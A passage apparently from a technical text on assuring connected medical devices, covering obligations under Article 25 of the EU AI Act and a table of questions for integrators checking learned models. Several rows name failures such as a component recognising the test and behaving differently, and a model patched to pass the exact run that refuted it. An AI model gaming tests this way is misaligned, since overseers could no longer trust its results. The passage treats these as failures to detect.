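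A separate duty applies when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by changing its purpose. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing and validation. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Trade secrets remain protected under both duties.

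The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the article, added fines for breaching these duties and postponed their start. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI systems in products covered by EU safety legislation, including medical devices.

Article 25 does not mention learned models, either as a substitute for the supplier's information or as evidence of compliance. An integrator could still use the agreement to get a better learned model, by asking for a spare unit to query, a reliable reset and an upper bound on the number of states. However, the article does not help when neither device contains AI, as with the laser and anaesthesia machine in the invented example. It also assumes a supplier and a provider who can sign an agreement, but devices that connect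 themselves on a hospital network may come from makers who have never dealt with each other.

### Questions for the integrator

Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, treats confidence as the absence of doubt and says it grows as people identify and remove reasons to doubt the claim, the evidence or the reasoning. The questions below follow that order, and each comes from a failure in an earlier example.

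| Question | Failure behind it |
|---|---|
| *Claim:* Who checked the list of hazards? | An automated search misses the fire if the laser's maker never classed the device as a source of energy |
| *Claim:* Did any run exercise the requirement? | MELA's models met the rule for leaving the alert state only because no recording showed an attack ending in that state |
| *Evidence:* What does the abstraction layer fill in or round off? | A layer that always inserts the right patient's number hides whether the machine obeys requests for the patient next door |
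| *Evidence:* How did the tester choose the sequences, and will the new system send similar ones? | Random tests usually miss a fifteen-step timeout that a laser with a single request meets in every long operation |
| *Evidence:* Do the results distinguish the conditions of use? | One error table for all pictures hid TaxiNet's much higher risk of failure in darkness |
| *Evidence:* Did the runs that checked the property also help to correct it? | A model can add an exception for exactly r t t t and then pass the run that refuted it |
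| *Evidence:* Which version and settings did the learner query? | An update that shortens the timeout to two time steps makes the repeating laser unsafe |
| *Evidence:* Could the component recognise the test? | Volkswagen's cars met the emission limits only on the test bench |
| *Reasoning:* What supports the bound on the states, apart from the time available for testing? | The machine with the ten-request limit passes all 15 tests |
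| *Reasoning:* Could the component do something that the model excludes? | The two-state hypothesis passes a laser that causes a fire |
| *Reasoning:* Do any of the monitor's numbers come from the component or its learned model? | A machine that behaves differently in use can raise the oxygen faster than it did in the test runs |
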